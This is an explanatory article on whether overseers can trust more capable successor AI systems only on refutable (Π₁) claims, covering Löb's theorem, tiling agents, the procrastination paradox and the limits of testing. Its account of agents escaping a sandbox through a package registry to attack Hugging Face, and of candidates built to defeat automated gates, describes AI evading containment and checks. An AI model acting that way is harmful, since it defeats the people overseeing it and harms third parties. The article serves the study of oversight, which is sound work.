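# Trusting successor AI systems only on claims a finite counterexample could refute

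## What it means to trust a successor only on refutable claims

In AI safety research, a *successor* is a system that takes over a task from an earlier system or a person, or that an earlier system builds. The earlier system or person is the *predecessor*. A company creates a successor when it replaces a model with a stronger one, and an AI agent creates one when it rewrites its own code. The *overseer*, a human or another AI system, decides whether the successor may act or whether to believe it. Once the successor is more capable than the overseer, it reaches conclusions that the overseer cannot work out independently. The overseer must then do without those conclusions or accept some of them on trust.

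One proposal is to trust a successor AI system only on *refutable claims*. A refutable claim is a claim that every case passes some mechanical check, such as "This program never sends the customer file to an outside address." If the claim is false, a single finite case is enough to refute it. This restriction comes from a result in mathematical logic about systems that reason by proof, but it appeals more widely because an overseer who accepts a false refutable claim has at least a chance of catching the mistake. The restriction may still be too narrow, since much of what people want from AI systems does not have this form. It may also allow too much trust, because the case that exposes a false claim may turn up only after the damage is done.

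### Why the predecessor cannot check everything

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why a predecessor cannot vet a smarter successor by working out what it would do. If the predecessor could check the successor's behaviour in every scenario, it would already know what the successor was going to do, and the successor would not be smarter. This is the "Vingean principle", named after Vernor Vinge. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an artificial general. Existing verification tools might ensure that the drone obeys its rules of engagement, but the general has to run a whole war and will come up with strategies that nobody listed beforehand.

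People have faced a mild version of this for decades. The essay *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers ran it without knowing its moves. They relied on an abstract belief, based on how it searched through possible games, that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively toward that goal. This one belief covered all of Deep Blue's moves. The predecessor of a more capable system similarly needs a policy for accepting conclusions that it has not rederived, and that policy can depend on the logical form of the conclusion.

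### Four classes of claim

A *claim* is any statement that is true or false regardless of who makes it. A *mechanical check* is a procedure that a computer can run on a given case and that always ends with a yes or no. "Run this program on this input for a thousand steps and see whether the file leaves the machine" is a mechanical check, because the step limit guarantees that it ends. Logicians sort claims by the quantifiers that come before the check, such as "for every case" or "for some case". The table gives the four simplest classes, where R is a mechanical check and v and w are cases. The lift in the examples runs for ever, so nobody can check all its trips.

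| Class | Form | A lift | An AI system | One finite observation can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Σ₁ (existence claim) | for some w, R(w) | Some day the lift will stick between floors. | Some prompt makes the model print a stored password. | establish it, never refute it |
| Π₁ (refutable claim) | for every w, R(w) | The lift never moves with its doors open. | No run ever sends the file out. | refute it, never establish it |
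| Σ₂ | for some v, for every w, R(v, w) | After some date the lift never breaks down again. | After some update the system never again deletes a log entry. | do neither |
| Π₂ | for every v, for some w, R(v, w) | The lift eventually comes to every call. | The system eventually obeys every stop order. | do neither |

An existence claim, such as the claim that some prompt extracts the password, needs no trust if the successor supplies an example, because the overseer can try that prompt. Hadzilacos (2025), in *The arithmetic hierarchy*, a University of Toronto course handout, calls such an example a certificate and the check that confirms it a verifier. But trying prompts can't refute the claim, because even after a thousand failures the next prompt may still work.

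If a successor claims that it will never send a particular file out, one run in which it does so refutes the claim, but no number of clean runs proves it. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, point out that only a proof can establish a true claim of this kind, because checked cases are enough only if they are known to cover every case. Without a proof, an overseer has only the successor's word and the absence of any failure so far.

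Finite evidence can neither refute nor confirm second-level claims such as "the system eventually obeys every stop order." A system that has ignored an order for an hour may still obey it in the next minute, and a hundred orders promptly obeyed do not show that it will obey the next one. A claim's class depends on its exact wording rather than its topic, so adding a deadline makes this claim refutable. If the claim is "the system obeys every stop order within ten seconds," ten seconds of recorded behaviour are enough to check each order.

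The order of "every" and "some" also matters. "For every attack there is a patch that stops it" has the Π₂ form, while "There is a patch that stops every attack" has the Σ₂ form and is a much stronger claim. The subscript counts alternating blocks of "every" and "some", so repeating the same word doesn't raise it. For example, "for every input and every number of steps" counts as one block, because a single number can code a pair. This ranking, called the *arithmetical hierarchy*, has no highest level.

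Hadzilacos's worked examples concern whether programs accept inputs, meaning that they stop and answer yes. The claim that a program accepts no input is Π₁, the claim that it accepts only finitely many inputs is Σ₂, and the claim that it accepts every input is Π₂. He also shows that one way of writing "these two programs accept the same inputs" places it in Π₂, while another, with the quantifiers in a different order, places it only in the larger class Π₃. A claim should be classified by its simplest correct formulation, so an overseer who applies the limit to a clumsy one could reject a claim that has an equivalent refutable version.

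### Requirements on running systems

Engineers usually state requirements for a program in terms of its behaviour over time. A *trace* is the sequence of events a running system produces. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models a trace as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program stops. A system meets a requirement if every trace it can produce is acceptable.

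A *safety property* is a requirement whose violations always show up after finitely many events and cannot be undone by later ones. A standard example is that two processes never enter a protected section of code at the same time. A *liveness property* is a requirement that something good eventually happens. No finite sequence of events can refute it, because some continuation would still satisfy it. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) gives the example of requiring that a variable x equal 3 at some point. However long x has had other values, it could equal 3 in the next state.

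Alpern and Schneider proved that every requirement combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "the program delivers the right answer" combines the safety property "it never stops with a wrong answer" with the liveness property "it stops". An overseer who trusts only refutable claims can accept an assurance of the first but not of the second.

Safety properties and refutable claims mostly go together. Kang and Kim write Viol(P, x, s) for the check that program P, run on input x for s steps, has broken the rule in question. The safety of P is then the Π₁ claim

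∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s),

that is, no input and no number of steps produces a violation. The fit is not perfect. Alpern and Schneider require a definite point at which the bad thing happens, but they do not require that a program can recognise it. Take the rule that a coding assistant never delivers a program that runs for ever. A violation happens at the moment of delivery and nothing afterwards repairs it, so this is a safety property. Yet no mechanical check can tell, for programs in general, whether they run for ever. Spelled out, the claim is that for every delivered program there is a step at which it stops, which has the Π₂ form. A safety property yields a refutable claim only when a mechanical check can spot the violation.

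### Proof, consistency and soundness

The limit on trust was first formulated for predecessors that reason by formal proof, so explaining it requires a few terms from logic. A *formal theory* consists of a precise language, a set of axioms that a machine can recognise, and rules for deriving new statements. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, has symbols for zero, "the next number after", addition and multiplication. Its axioms fix how these behave, for instance that adding zero to a number leaves it unchanged. They also include induction, the principle that if zero has a property, and whenever a number has it the next number does too, then all numbers have it. A *proof* is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule.

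Checking a proof is mechanical, however hard it was to find. "Peano arithmetic proves this statement" is therefore an existence claim, and a single proof establishes it. A theory is *consistent* if it does not prove a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The claim that a theory is consistent is refutable, since one proof of 0 = 1 in the theory would show it to be false.

A theory is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, because 0 = 1 is false, but a consistent theory can be unsound. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, states that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Peano arithmetic therefore does not prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" creates no contradiction. The enlarged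 theory is consistent but unsound, because it proves the false statement that 0 = 1 can be derived from the original axioms.

The false theorem in this example is an existence claim. Soundness can be defined separately for each class of claim. A theory is *Π₁-sound* if every refutable claim it proves is true, even if it also proves false claims of other kinds. The enlarged theory is sound in this weaker sense. Every consistent theory with enough arithmetic is Π₁-sound, and the narrow form of the proposal depends on that fact.

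### The proposal in its narrow and wide forms

In the narrow form, predecessor and successor are both programs that act only when they have proved that an action serves their goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, used such programs to study *tiling*, in which an agent approves a successor of the same design, which can approve another, without end. To approve a successor, the agent has to accept that any action the successor proves good for the goal really is good for it. An agent cannot in general prove this about a successor that reasons in the same theory, which is known as the *Löbian obstacle*. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, a note on work with Paul Christiano, found a way for each agent to approve its successor if the goal is a refutable claim. The note's example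 is "do not destroy the world", assuming a bounded computation can check whether the world is still there at a given time.

Fallenstein showed that refutable goals are enough for one construction, but did not rule out other constructions that could do more. "Only refutable claims" is therefore a stricter rule than the result establishes.

It is also unclear how widely the narrow form applies, because few people expect advanced AI systems to work by proof alone. Fallenstein and Soares call this unlikely in the abstract in MIRI's *New report*, but defend proof-based agents as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. Whether the obstacle affects agents that reason with probabilities is less clear. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) cite Stuart Armstrong's observation that it does not, but add that he had no positive result to put in its place. Soares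 and Fallenstein had reported that many of the same difficulties carry over to early probabilistic logics. Both statements can be true if the trouble depends on how a probabilistic agent represents its own reasoning, but together they give little reason to assume that the narrow result describes any system now in use.

The wide form extends the limit to human overseers, so that a person who tests a successor, watches it with a monitor (a program that reports or stops violations as they occur) or demands a proof would also trust it only on refutable claims. This is better read as an open question than as anyone's doctrine. Kang and Kim supply much of the vocabulary by classifying a program's safety as a Π₁ claim, but they draw a much stricter conclusion. Because no list of passed tests can establish such a claim, they want a system that contains an agent to be proved safe before anyone deploys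 it.

The two forms of trust rest on different reasons. In the narrow setting, a predecessor has a proof that its successor's theory is consistent, and from this it can derive that the successor's refutable theorems are true, without waiting for counterexamples. A human overseer usually has no such proof, especially if the successor does not reason in a formal theory. The overseer can rely only on the fact that a single counterexample can refute a false claim of this kind. This is a much weaker reason for trust, and its strength depends on whether anyone finds the counterexample and what they do with it.

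### A counterexample that exists, one that people recognise, and one that they find in time

The logical form of a refutable claim guarantees only that a counterexample exists if the claim is false. To benefit from this, the overseer must also be able to recognize the counterexample and must find it before relying on the claim does harm.

A mechanical check can recognize a counterexample to a purely formal claim, but overseers care about the claim they had in mind, which the formal one may not match. Suppose the check for "no run ever sends the file out" looks for the file's bytes in outgoing traffic. A run that encrypts the file before sending it passes the check. Kang and Kim distinguish this gap, between the formal specification and what people intended, from the gap between the model of the system and the actual system on the servers.

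They place the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 in that second gap. OpenAI was running agents on hacking exercises inside an isolated environment. The agents got out through the package registry, a component with limited internet access, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but according to Kang and Kim, the tests treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, when it could also send its own requests from the server. They add that a safety proof for the environment as modeled in the tests would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped. Soares and Fallenstein give an older example of a search program that was meant to design an oscillator. It instead used tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included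 only the parts that seemed relevant would not have contained that solution.

Finding the counterexample is a separate difficulty. A tester might run a program on inputs in some order and stop after a number of attempts that it computes beforehand. Kang and Kim prove that if no procedure can sort all programs correctly into safe and unsafe, any such tester reports "no violation found" on infinitely many unsafe programs. If it missed only finitely many, one could list those programs, answer "unsafe" for each program on the list, and follow the tester on the rest. This would sort all programs correctly, which contradicts the assumption. The proof does not depend on how the tester chooses its inputs, so it applies equally to blind enumeration and to a model trained on every known exploit. A better model finds more violations in the same number of attempts, but finding none still does not prove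 that a program is safe.

This theorem concerns a method applied to all programs, so it does not rule out a proof that one particular program is safe. A tester could also fail on infinitely many contrived programs and still catch nearly every fault in the software that people write. How often it catches such faults is an empirical question.

Real computers have finite memory, so an overseer could in principle examine every state. But a machine with n bits of memory has up to 2ⁿ states, which is about 10⁹⁰ for only 300 bits (less than 40 bytes). For the overseer of an actual system, the untested states might as well be infinite in number, as Kang and Kim say.

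A search that eventually tries every input will find a violation if there is one. On a safe program it runs forever, and while it runs the overseer cannot tell whether the program is safe or the search has not yet reached a violation. Mathematicians can tolerate this because a failed search for a proof wastes only their effort. An overseer who has put the successor to work is relying on the claim in the meantime, and a more capable successor is likely to be better at searching than the overseer. Fallenstein's example, the claim that a successor will not destroy the world, is the extreme case. If that claim is false, the first real-world event to refute it is the destruction of the world, so refutability helps the overseer only if the counterexample turns up beforehand, in the code or in a simulation.

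## Why a predecessor cannot trust everything its successor proves

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed in 2013 that an agent which acts only on proofs cannot justify accepting everything its successor proves. This holds even when both reason from the same axioms by the same rules, which the predecessor already relies on. If the predecessor could accept everything its successor proved, there would be no need to single out refutable claims.

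### The step that needs trust

The agent in their model has a goal G, which is a statement about the world, such as "the cargo reaches the port." It takes an action only after proving, in some formal theory T, that taking the action implies G. One available action is to build a successor that follows the same rule with a theory T′. Before building the successor, the agent must prove that doing so implies G, without working out what the successor will do. The natural proof is as follows.

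1. The successor's code lets it take an action only after it has found a proof in T′ that the action implies G.
2. So if the successor takes an action b, then T′ proves "b implies G".
3. Whatever T′ proves is true.
4. So if the successor takes b, then b does imply G, and G comes about.
5. The successor will take some action.
6. So building the successor leads to G.

The agent can establish steps 1 and 2 by reading the successor's code. Step 5 is usually harmless, for example if the successor can fall back on a slow method that is known to work. Step 3 is the soundness of T′, which the agent can't establish from the code, because the code shows that the successor acts only on proofs in T′ but not that their conclusions are true.

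The agent might try to skip step 3 by checking the proofs itself. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. The assistant reasons in the same system as the machine and reports that it has proved a sentence A, which would justify some action. The machine can conclude that A is provable, but not that A is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it has already concluded that the check will succeed. If the proof is astronomically long, the machine can't check it.

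A partial remedy for this case is to program the machine to act on "A is provable" wherever it would act on A. Some gaps remain. For instance, the machine might prove "either A holds or A is provable" without proving either half, and then it would not be permitted to act. Delegation is harder still, because a successor that acts for itself will find its proofs later, so the predecessor has to endorse all of them in advance. Weaver suggests avoiding this by letting the second agent think but not act, which turns the successor back into an assistant. That helps only where the predecessor can stay in charge of every action.

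### Löb's theorem

An agent that improves its own code would normally want to keep its standards of proof, so the important case is when T′ is the same theory as T. Step 3 then requires T to prove □φ → φ, where □φ means "T proves φ", for every statement φ on which the successor might act.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved what is now called *Löb's theorem*: if T contains enough arithmetic and proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. T can therefore prove that φ is true if T proves it only when T proves φ anyway, even though this looks like a principle any sensible theory would include.

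The proof resembles an old puzzle about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Gödel's technique for encoding sentences as numbers lets us construct a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ", written □L → φ. Now assume T proves □φ → φ.

1. Imagine that T has a proof of L. Then T also proves □L → φ, because that is what L amounts to. Checking a proof is mechanical, so T can confirm that the proof of L exists, which means that T proves □L. Put together, these give a proof of φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □L → □φ.
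2. By assumption T proves □φ → φ. Chaining the two together, T proves □L → φ.
3. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T has now actually proved L.
4. T can check that proof, so T proves □L.
5. From □L and □L → φ, T proves φ.

This argument holds for any φ. If φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that T is consistent, and by Löb's theorem, if T proves this, it also proves 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem again. A theory that proved □φ → φ for every φ would prove every statement.

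*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) applies this to an agent with a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof that the expected result is at least as good as the default's. To approve a successor of the same design, the agent must prove that the successor's choices will be at least as good as the successor's default. If the agent's theory could prove that everything it proves is true, then by Löb's theorem it would prove that *every* possible action is at least as good as the default, and any suggestion would pass. With an ordinary theory such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the argument stops at step 3, and the agent cannot approve even an obviously safe rewrite.

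The same difficulty affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite beneficial. The machine has to prove that rewriting is better than continuing unchanged. Continuing unchanged means running a later copy of itself, whose theory it cannot prove consistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so the machine cannot rule out that the copy would happen to approve the best possible plan for bad reasons. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine cannot prove any rewrite strictly better than continuing unchanged.

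The problem extends beyond arithmetic. Apart from the self-referential sentence, the proof of Löb's theorem uses only three facts: whatever T proves, it also proves that it proves; T can prove this about itself; and T can combine proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) applies the same reasoning to operators for "the agent knows" and "the agent believes". It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they can express self-referential sentences. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on some of these logics. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the problem, but an agent's designer who adopts either one has to give up some familiar assumption about knowledge or belief.

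### An agent that can rewrite itself only seven times

Löb's theorem does not stop T from proving that whatever a weaker theory proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this with a tower of theories. T₀ is ZFC, T₁ is T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₇ can complete step 3 for a successor that reasons in T₆, which can do the same for a successor in T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent reasons in T₀ and can no longer use the argument to approve any successor. All the theories in the tower are consistent if ZFC remains consistent after adding a "strongly inaccessible cardinal", a certain very large infinite set. Mathematicians usually make this assumption when they want to prove ZFC consistent.

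Starting at a higher level only delays the end. The tower can be extended beyond all the finite levels with a theory that justifies trust in every Tₙ. But an agent using that theory has to give its successor one particular Tₙ, which has only finitely many levels below it. These levels are labeled by ordinals, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

Each step down also reduces what an agent can prove, so a chain of agents that were supposed to become more capable would have to become worse at mathematics with every generation. Suppose that the bottom theory is Peano arithmetic rather than ZFC. Goodstein sequences start from a whole number and follow a fixed rule that usually makes them grow enormously before they fall to zero. Peano arithmetic proves that the sequence reaches zero for each particular starting number, but it does not prove the single statement that this happens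 for all of them. The next theory up does, because it includes the principle that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the general point that the successor's theorems are only a part of the predecessor's.

### An endless sequence of theories, each vouching for the next

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for an endless sequence of theories, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each theory supports trust in the next. The obvious attempt is to let each Tₙ be Peano arithmetic plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. No theory has axioms stating that its own theorems are true, but T₀ can prove that any proof in T₀ becomes a proof in T₁ when every index is raised by one. T₀ can therefore prove that if it proved 0 = 1, T₁ would prove it too, and 0 = 1 would then be true by T₀'s axioms. Since T₀ also proves that 0 ≠ 1, it proves its own consistency,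 which makes it inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The repair makes the axioms conditional. Tₙ's axiom is now that *if n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC*, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. Proofs are finite texts that can be encoded as numbers, so the condition can be checked mechanically for any particular n. As long as ZFC is consistent, the check succeeds, and Tₙ can still prove that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. The argument that raised the indices no longer works, because it needs a proof of the condition for all n at once. That would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot do.

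The repaired theories are consistent. Suppose T₀ proved a contradiction. Then one of the added axioms used in that proof would be false, so its condition would hold and T₁ would prove something false. The same reasoning would apply to T₁, T₂ and all the others, so every condition would hold and ZFC would be consistent. This argument needs only a theory slightly stronger than Peano arithmetic. If T₀ were inconsistent, that theory could therefore prove ZFC consistent, which it is too weak to do.

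But Fallenstein points out that the theories are not sound. T₀ can show that if the condition held for every n, the old argument would lead to a contradiction. T₀ therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, meaning that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, which is false if ZFC is consistent.

This false theorem is the claim that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. For each specific number, T₀ also proves that it does *not* encode such a proof. These results never add up to a contradiction, because there are always more numbers to check. Such a theory has only "nonstandard" models, meaning that every structure satisfying its axioms contains extra elements that come after all the ordinary numbers. The supposed proof of 0 = 1 is one of these extra elements.

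The 2013 paper contains a second construction, and Weaver calls both clever but nonstandard in flavour. He suspects that any solution will have this flavour unless somebody changes the problem, and his own attempt has it too. Each of his agents works to a standard that depends on an unspecified number, which falls by one with every successor yet never runs out. He suggests thinking of it as a very large number that nobody has fixed.

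### The button that nobody presses

The *procrastination paradox* shows how the same kind of error as a false theorem about ZFC can spoil an ordinary goal, such as moving cargo. Yudkowsky described the paradox in one of the short technical reports that followed a December 2013 workshop, and MIRI announced the reports in *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013).

In Fallenstein and Soares's version, an agent wants a certain button pressed and does not care when. On each turn it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, the same program faces the same choice on the next turn. The agent reasons that its next version will either press the button or have proved that the button will be pressed later. Because it trusts such proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed in either case and that it can do nothing now. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button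 is never pressed.

We can turn the story into a theorem about a sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. Suppose that a computer can list the theories, that each contains enough arithmetic, and that each proves that everything the next one proves is true. Agent n waits if Tₙ proves that some later agent will press the button, and otherwise presses it.

Tₙ can prove that agent n+1 either presses the button or waits because Tₙ₊₁ proves that some still later agent will press. In the second case, Tₙ concludes that a later agent will press, since it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound. Tₙ therefore proves that some agent after n presses the button, which is exactly the condition under which agent n waits. This holds for every n, so every agent waits, and every theory in the list proves the false statement that a later agent will press.

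So no such list can consist of sound theories. Some theories in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's sequence were therefore bound to prove falsehoods of some kind, and a cleverer condition on the axioms would not have prevented this.

A working agent cannot search for a proof forever, so it needs a time limit after which it presses the button. In a sequence like Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's, the proof that leads an agent to wait is short, so a generous limit leaves enough time to find it. With the limit in place, a mechanical check can determine whether a given agent presses. "Some later agent presses the button" is then an existence claim, so even a perfect record of every turn so far could never show that the agents were wrong.

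If the goal were to press the button within ten turns, the claim that the agents will achieve it would be refutable, and the tenth agent could not pass the job on. This fits with Fallenstein's result that an endless sequence of *sound* theories becomes possible when each proves the next one sound only for refutable claims.

The paradox also shows a benefit of the Löbian obstacle. An agent that reasons in plain ZFC presses the button because it can't vouch for its next version and so can't complete the argument for waiting. Fallenstein and Soares describe the obstacle as how the paradox is solved in ZFC. Refusing to trust a successor blocks harmless rewrites as well as endless postponement, so anyone who removes the obstacle needs another way to ensure that the button gets pressed.

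Some readers doubt that the procrastination paradox tells us much about real machines. In the discussion of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, one commenter objects that the agents' argument has no base case. If the universe is finite, or if the designers make sure the chain of successors ends, some agent has to press the button. Another commenter replies that giving very late outcomes very little weight can probably rule out the paradox. But an agent with such preferences would consider it almost as good for a wonderful civilization to last some fixed time and then die as for it to last indefinitely, and not everyone will accept that.

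The objection holds against the literal story, since no real chain of successors is infinite, but a finite chain can still delay the job for a long time. If a thousand successors are possible, the first 999 can all put the job off and still be right that the last one will do it. An overseer who does not know which successor will be last is in much the same position as one watching an infinite chain.

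### What a model built on proofs says about real systems

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the paper, Yudkowsky calls the model "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He compares it to a description of how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. He argues that such a description is far from Deep Blue, but someone who can't give one is confused about the rules or about what choosing a move involves. He adds that he can't be certain the comparison holds for self-modifying AI.

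He also says he started from proofs rather than tests because the risks accumulate if each rewrite carries its own independent risk of disaster. At one per cent per rewrite, the chance of getting through a hundred rewrites is about 37 per cent. A proof adds no such risk at each step as long as its axioms are true, and a computer chip is predictable enough for proofs about code to apply.

A critic in the same discussion thought this starting point was close to arbitrary. The critic argued that one could equally model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own scoring rules, and that billions of other models might be just as likely to resemble the real thing. Yudkowsky answered that a first formal model is useful because it makes its own failures easy to state. For example, one can say exactly why this model does not cover probabilistic reasoning,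 where new evidence can overturn a conclusion, unlike in a proof. That is a fair defence of the work, but it gives no reason to expect the obstacle in other kinds of system.

People now build a different kind of system. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that propose changes to their own code, prompts or model weights. A reward model, a suite of tests or an automated reviewer typically accepts or rejects each change. None of these proves anything about the successor, so Löb's theorem does not apply to them directly.

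One reason Fallenstein and Soares give for studying agents that act only on proofs, though such agents are unrealistic, is that logic suits code much better than it suits the physical world. An AI system that wanted very high confidence in some property of its next version's source code would probably use formal logic, even if it used other methods elsewhere. This has become easier to believe. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in verification and in language models makes it worth requiring a program's changes to itself to carry proofs. But *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects that "logical certainty is an illusion", because even an agent that relies on proofs must assume a probability distribution over the environments it might face. Fallenstein and Soares's agent makes such an assumption, so its proofs are only as reliable as that distribution.

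The other reason is that similar problems probably arise without proofs. The button story applies to any agent that trusts its successor's reasoning enough, and Fallenstein and Soares note that one system built on probabilities fails in the same way.

Moser and colleagues give a different example, which applies to the automated gates in use today. Suppose that a program counts as good if it outputs 1 on a certain input, and that the current program outputs 0. A candidate replacement contains a copy of the gate and runs that copy on the candidate's own code. The candidate then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate is wrong either way, because it accepts the candidate only when the჻candidate is no improvement and rejects it only when it is one. So no gate that always reaches a verdict can judge every candidate correctly, and no gate that makes random choices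 can keep its error rate below one third on every candidate.

This result and the Löbian obstacle both come from self-reference, but they limit different things. Moser and colleagues' theorem rules out a gate that never wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects a change. It still allows one that accepts only real improvements but sometimes rejects a good one, which may be all a cautious overseer needs. Löb's theorem limits even a cautious agent, because even when a successor is trustworthy, the agent cannot establish this by the argument it would most naturally use.

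Engineers can avoid both results by settling for weaker guarantees. Moser and colleagues recover their guarantees by limiting how long each candidate runs and how many candidates there are, but the guarantees then cover only the score measured within those limits. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the Löbian obstacle as a bar to fully certifying a successor, and its design for self-improvement requires only approximate trust over a bounded period.

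## Why consistency is enough for refutable claims

A predecessor that cannot prove its successor's theory sound may still be able to prove it consistent. Consistency is weaker than soundness, since a consistent theory may still prove falsehoods, but if the theory contains basic arithmetic, every refutable claim it proves is true. A proof of consistency is therefore enough for the predecessor to accept all the refutable claims that such a theory proves.

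### The argument

Let T be a consistent theory with enough arithmetic to reproduce any finite calculation. If T proves "for every w, R(w)", where R is a mechanical check, then that claim is true.

1. Imagine that it is false. Then some particular case, say number 4,817, fails the check.
2. The check is mechanical, so running it on case 4,817 takes finitely many steps and ends with "no".
3. T can reproduce those steps as a proof, so T proves that case 4,817 fails.
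4. T also proves that every case passes, and therefore that case 4,817 passes.
5. So T proves a contradiction. But T is consistent, so there is no such case.

As long as T is consistent, the claim is true no matter how T proved it. The proof may be too long for anyone to read, use infinite sets that the overseer does not believe in, or even rest on a false axiom.

Conversely, a theory whose refutable theorems are all true must be consistent, because it cannot prove the refutable claim 0 = 1, which a calculation shows to be false. Raatikainen (2011) states in *Inconsistency of P*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, that consistency and Π₁-soundness are equivalent for any theory that proves every true existence claim. That condition is what "enough arithmetic" means. Without it, a consistent theory can prove a false refutable claim. A theory whose only axiom is 1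 + 1 = 3, for example, is consistent because it has no rules for addition from which to derive the right answer.

A predecessor that acts only on proofs must be able to carry out this argument in its own theory. Peano arithmetic is strong enough for this. According to *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023), a far weaker theory already proves that consistency is equivalent to the truth of all provable refutable claims, as long as a proposed counterexample to each claim can be checked quickly.

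### A false axiom that does no harm to refutable claims

Peano arithmetic remains consistent when the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is added, even though this axiom amounts to the false claim that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. The mathematics blogger Yan Sheng calls this *ω-inconsistency*, which means that a theory proves that some number has a property but also proves, for each number, that it lacks the property.

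Suppose a successor that reasons in this theory plans to start a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, and to ship some cargo when the program stops. The successor can prove that the program will stop and the cargo will ship, but in fact the program runs forever and the cargo never ships. However, if the same successor proves that a program never sends out the customer file, then the program never does. If the program did send the file, it would do so after finitely many steps, and the theory could prove this by working through those steps. The theory would then be inconsistent.

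So consistency does not guarantee that a theory proves only true existence claims. Gödel's original proof that a theory leaves a certain sentence undecided assumes that the theory has this property. Van Oosten (2013), in *Is PA + ~Con(PA) a complete theory?*, points out that Peano arithmetic with the false axiom does not meet this assumption. J. Barkley Rosser later constructed a different sentence, which can be proved undecided by assuming only that the theory is consistent.

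The argument also fails for Π₂ claims such as "the system eventually obeys every stop order". No finite calculation establishes that the system never obeys a given order, so the theory may be unable to prove this, and then the false claim does not lead to a contradiction.

### Hilbert's precedent

In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert proposed much the same kind of trust for mathematics. Critics such as L. E. J. Brouwer objected to proofs that treat infinite collections as complete objects. Hilbert separated "real" propositions, such as 7 + 5 = 12, which a calculation can verify, from "ideal" propositions, which need not mean anything by themselves. He wanted to keep the ideal propositions as tools, provided someone proved that they never lead to a contradiction. That proof could use only "finitary" methods, meaning elementary reasoning about concrete symbols, which even the critics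 would accept.

Hilbert's *The Foundations of Mathematics* (1927) applies the argument to Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ when p is greater than 2. Suppose someone has proved the theorem by ideal methods. If four particular numbers satisfied the equation, one could write the arithmetic confirming this as a formal proof. The ideal proof would imply that the same numbers do not satisfy it, so the system would be inconsistent. A proof of consistency rules this out. Someone who rejects infinite collections can therefore accept Fermat's theorem based on a proof that uses them.

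According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, Hermann Weyl complained that Hilbert wanted to "secure not truth, but the consistency of analysis". The complaint is fair for some claims but not for refutable ones, because consistency does secure their truth. An overseer who trusts a successor only on refutable claims treats its other conclusions much as Hilbert treated ideal propositions. The successor may use them to reach a refutable claim, but the overseer has no reason yet to believe them.

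Hilbert also had a method for proving consistency, which *Hilbert's Program and Infinity* (Zach 2026) explains in detail. The method replaces "there is a number with property A" with a placeholder that stands for one such number. Suppose an alleged proof of 0 ≠ 0 contains a single placeholder. We first replace it with 0, so that every line is about particular numbers and we can calculate whether the axioms in the proof are true. If one of them is false, it has the form "if k has property A, then 0 has it", where k has the property and 0 does not. We then search upwards from 0 for the least number with the property, and using that number instead of 0 makes all the axioms true. Valid steps from true axioms cannot end in 0 ≠ 0, so there was no such proof.

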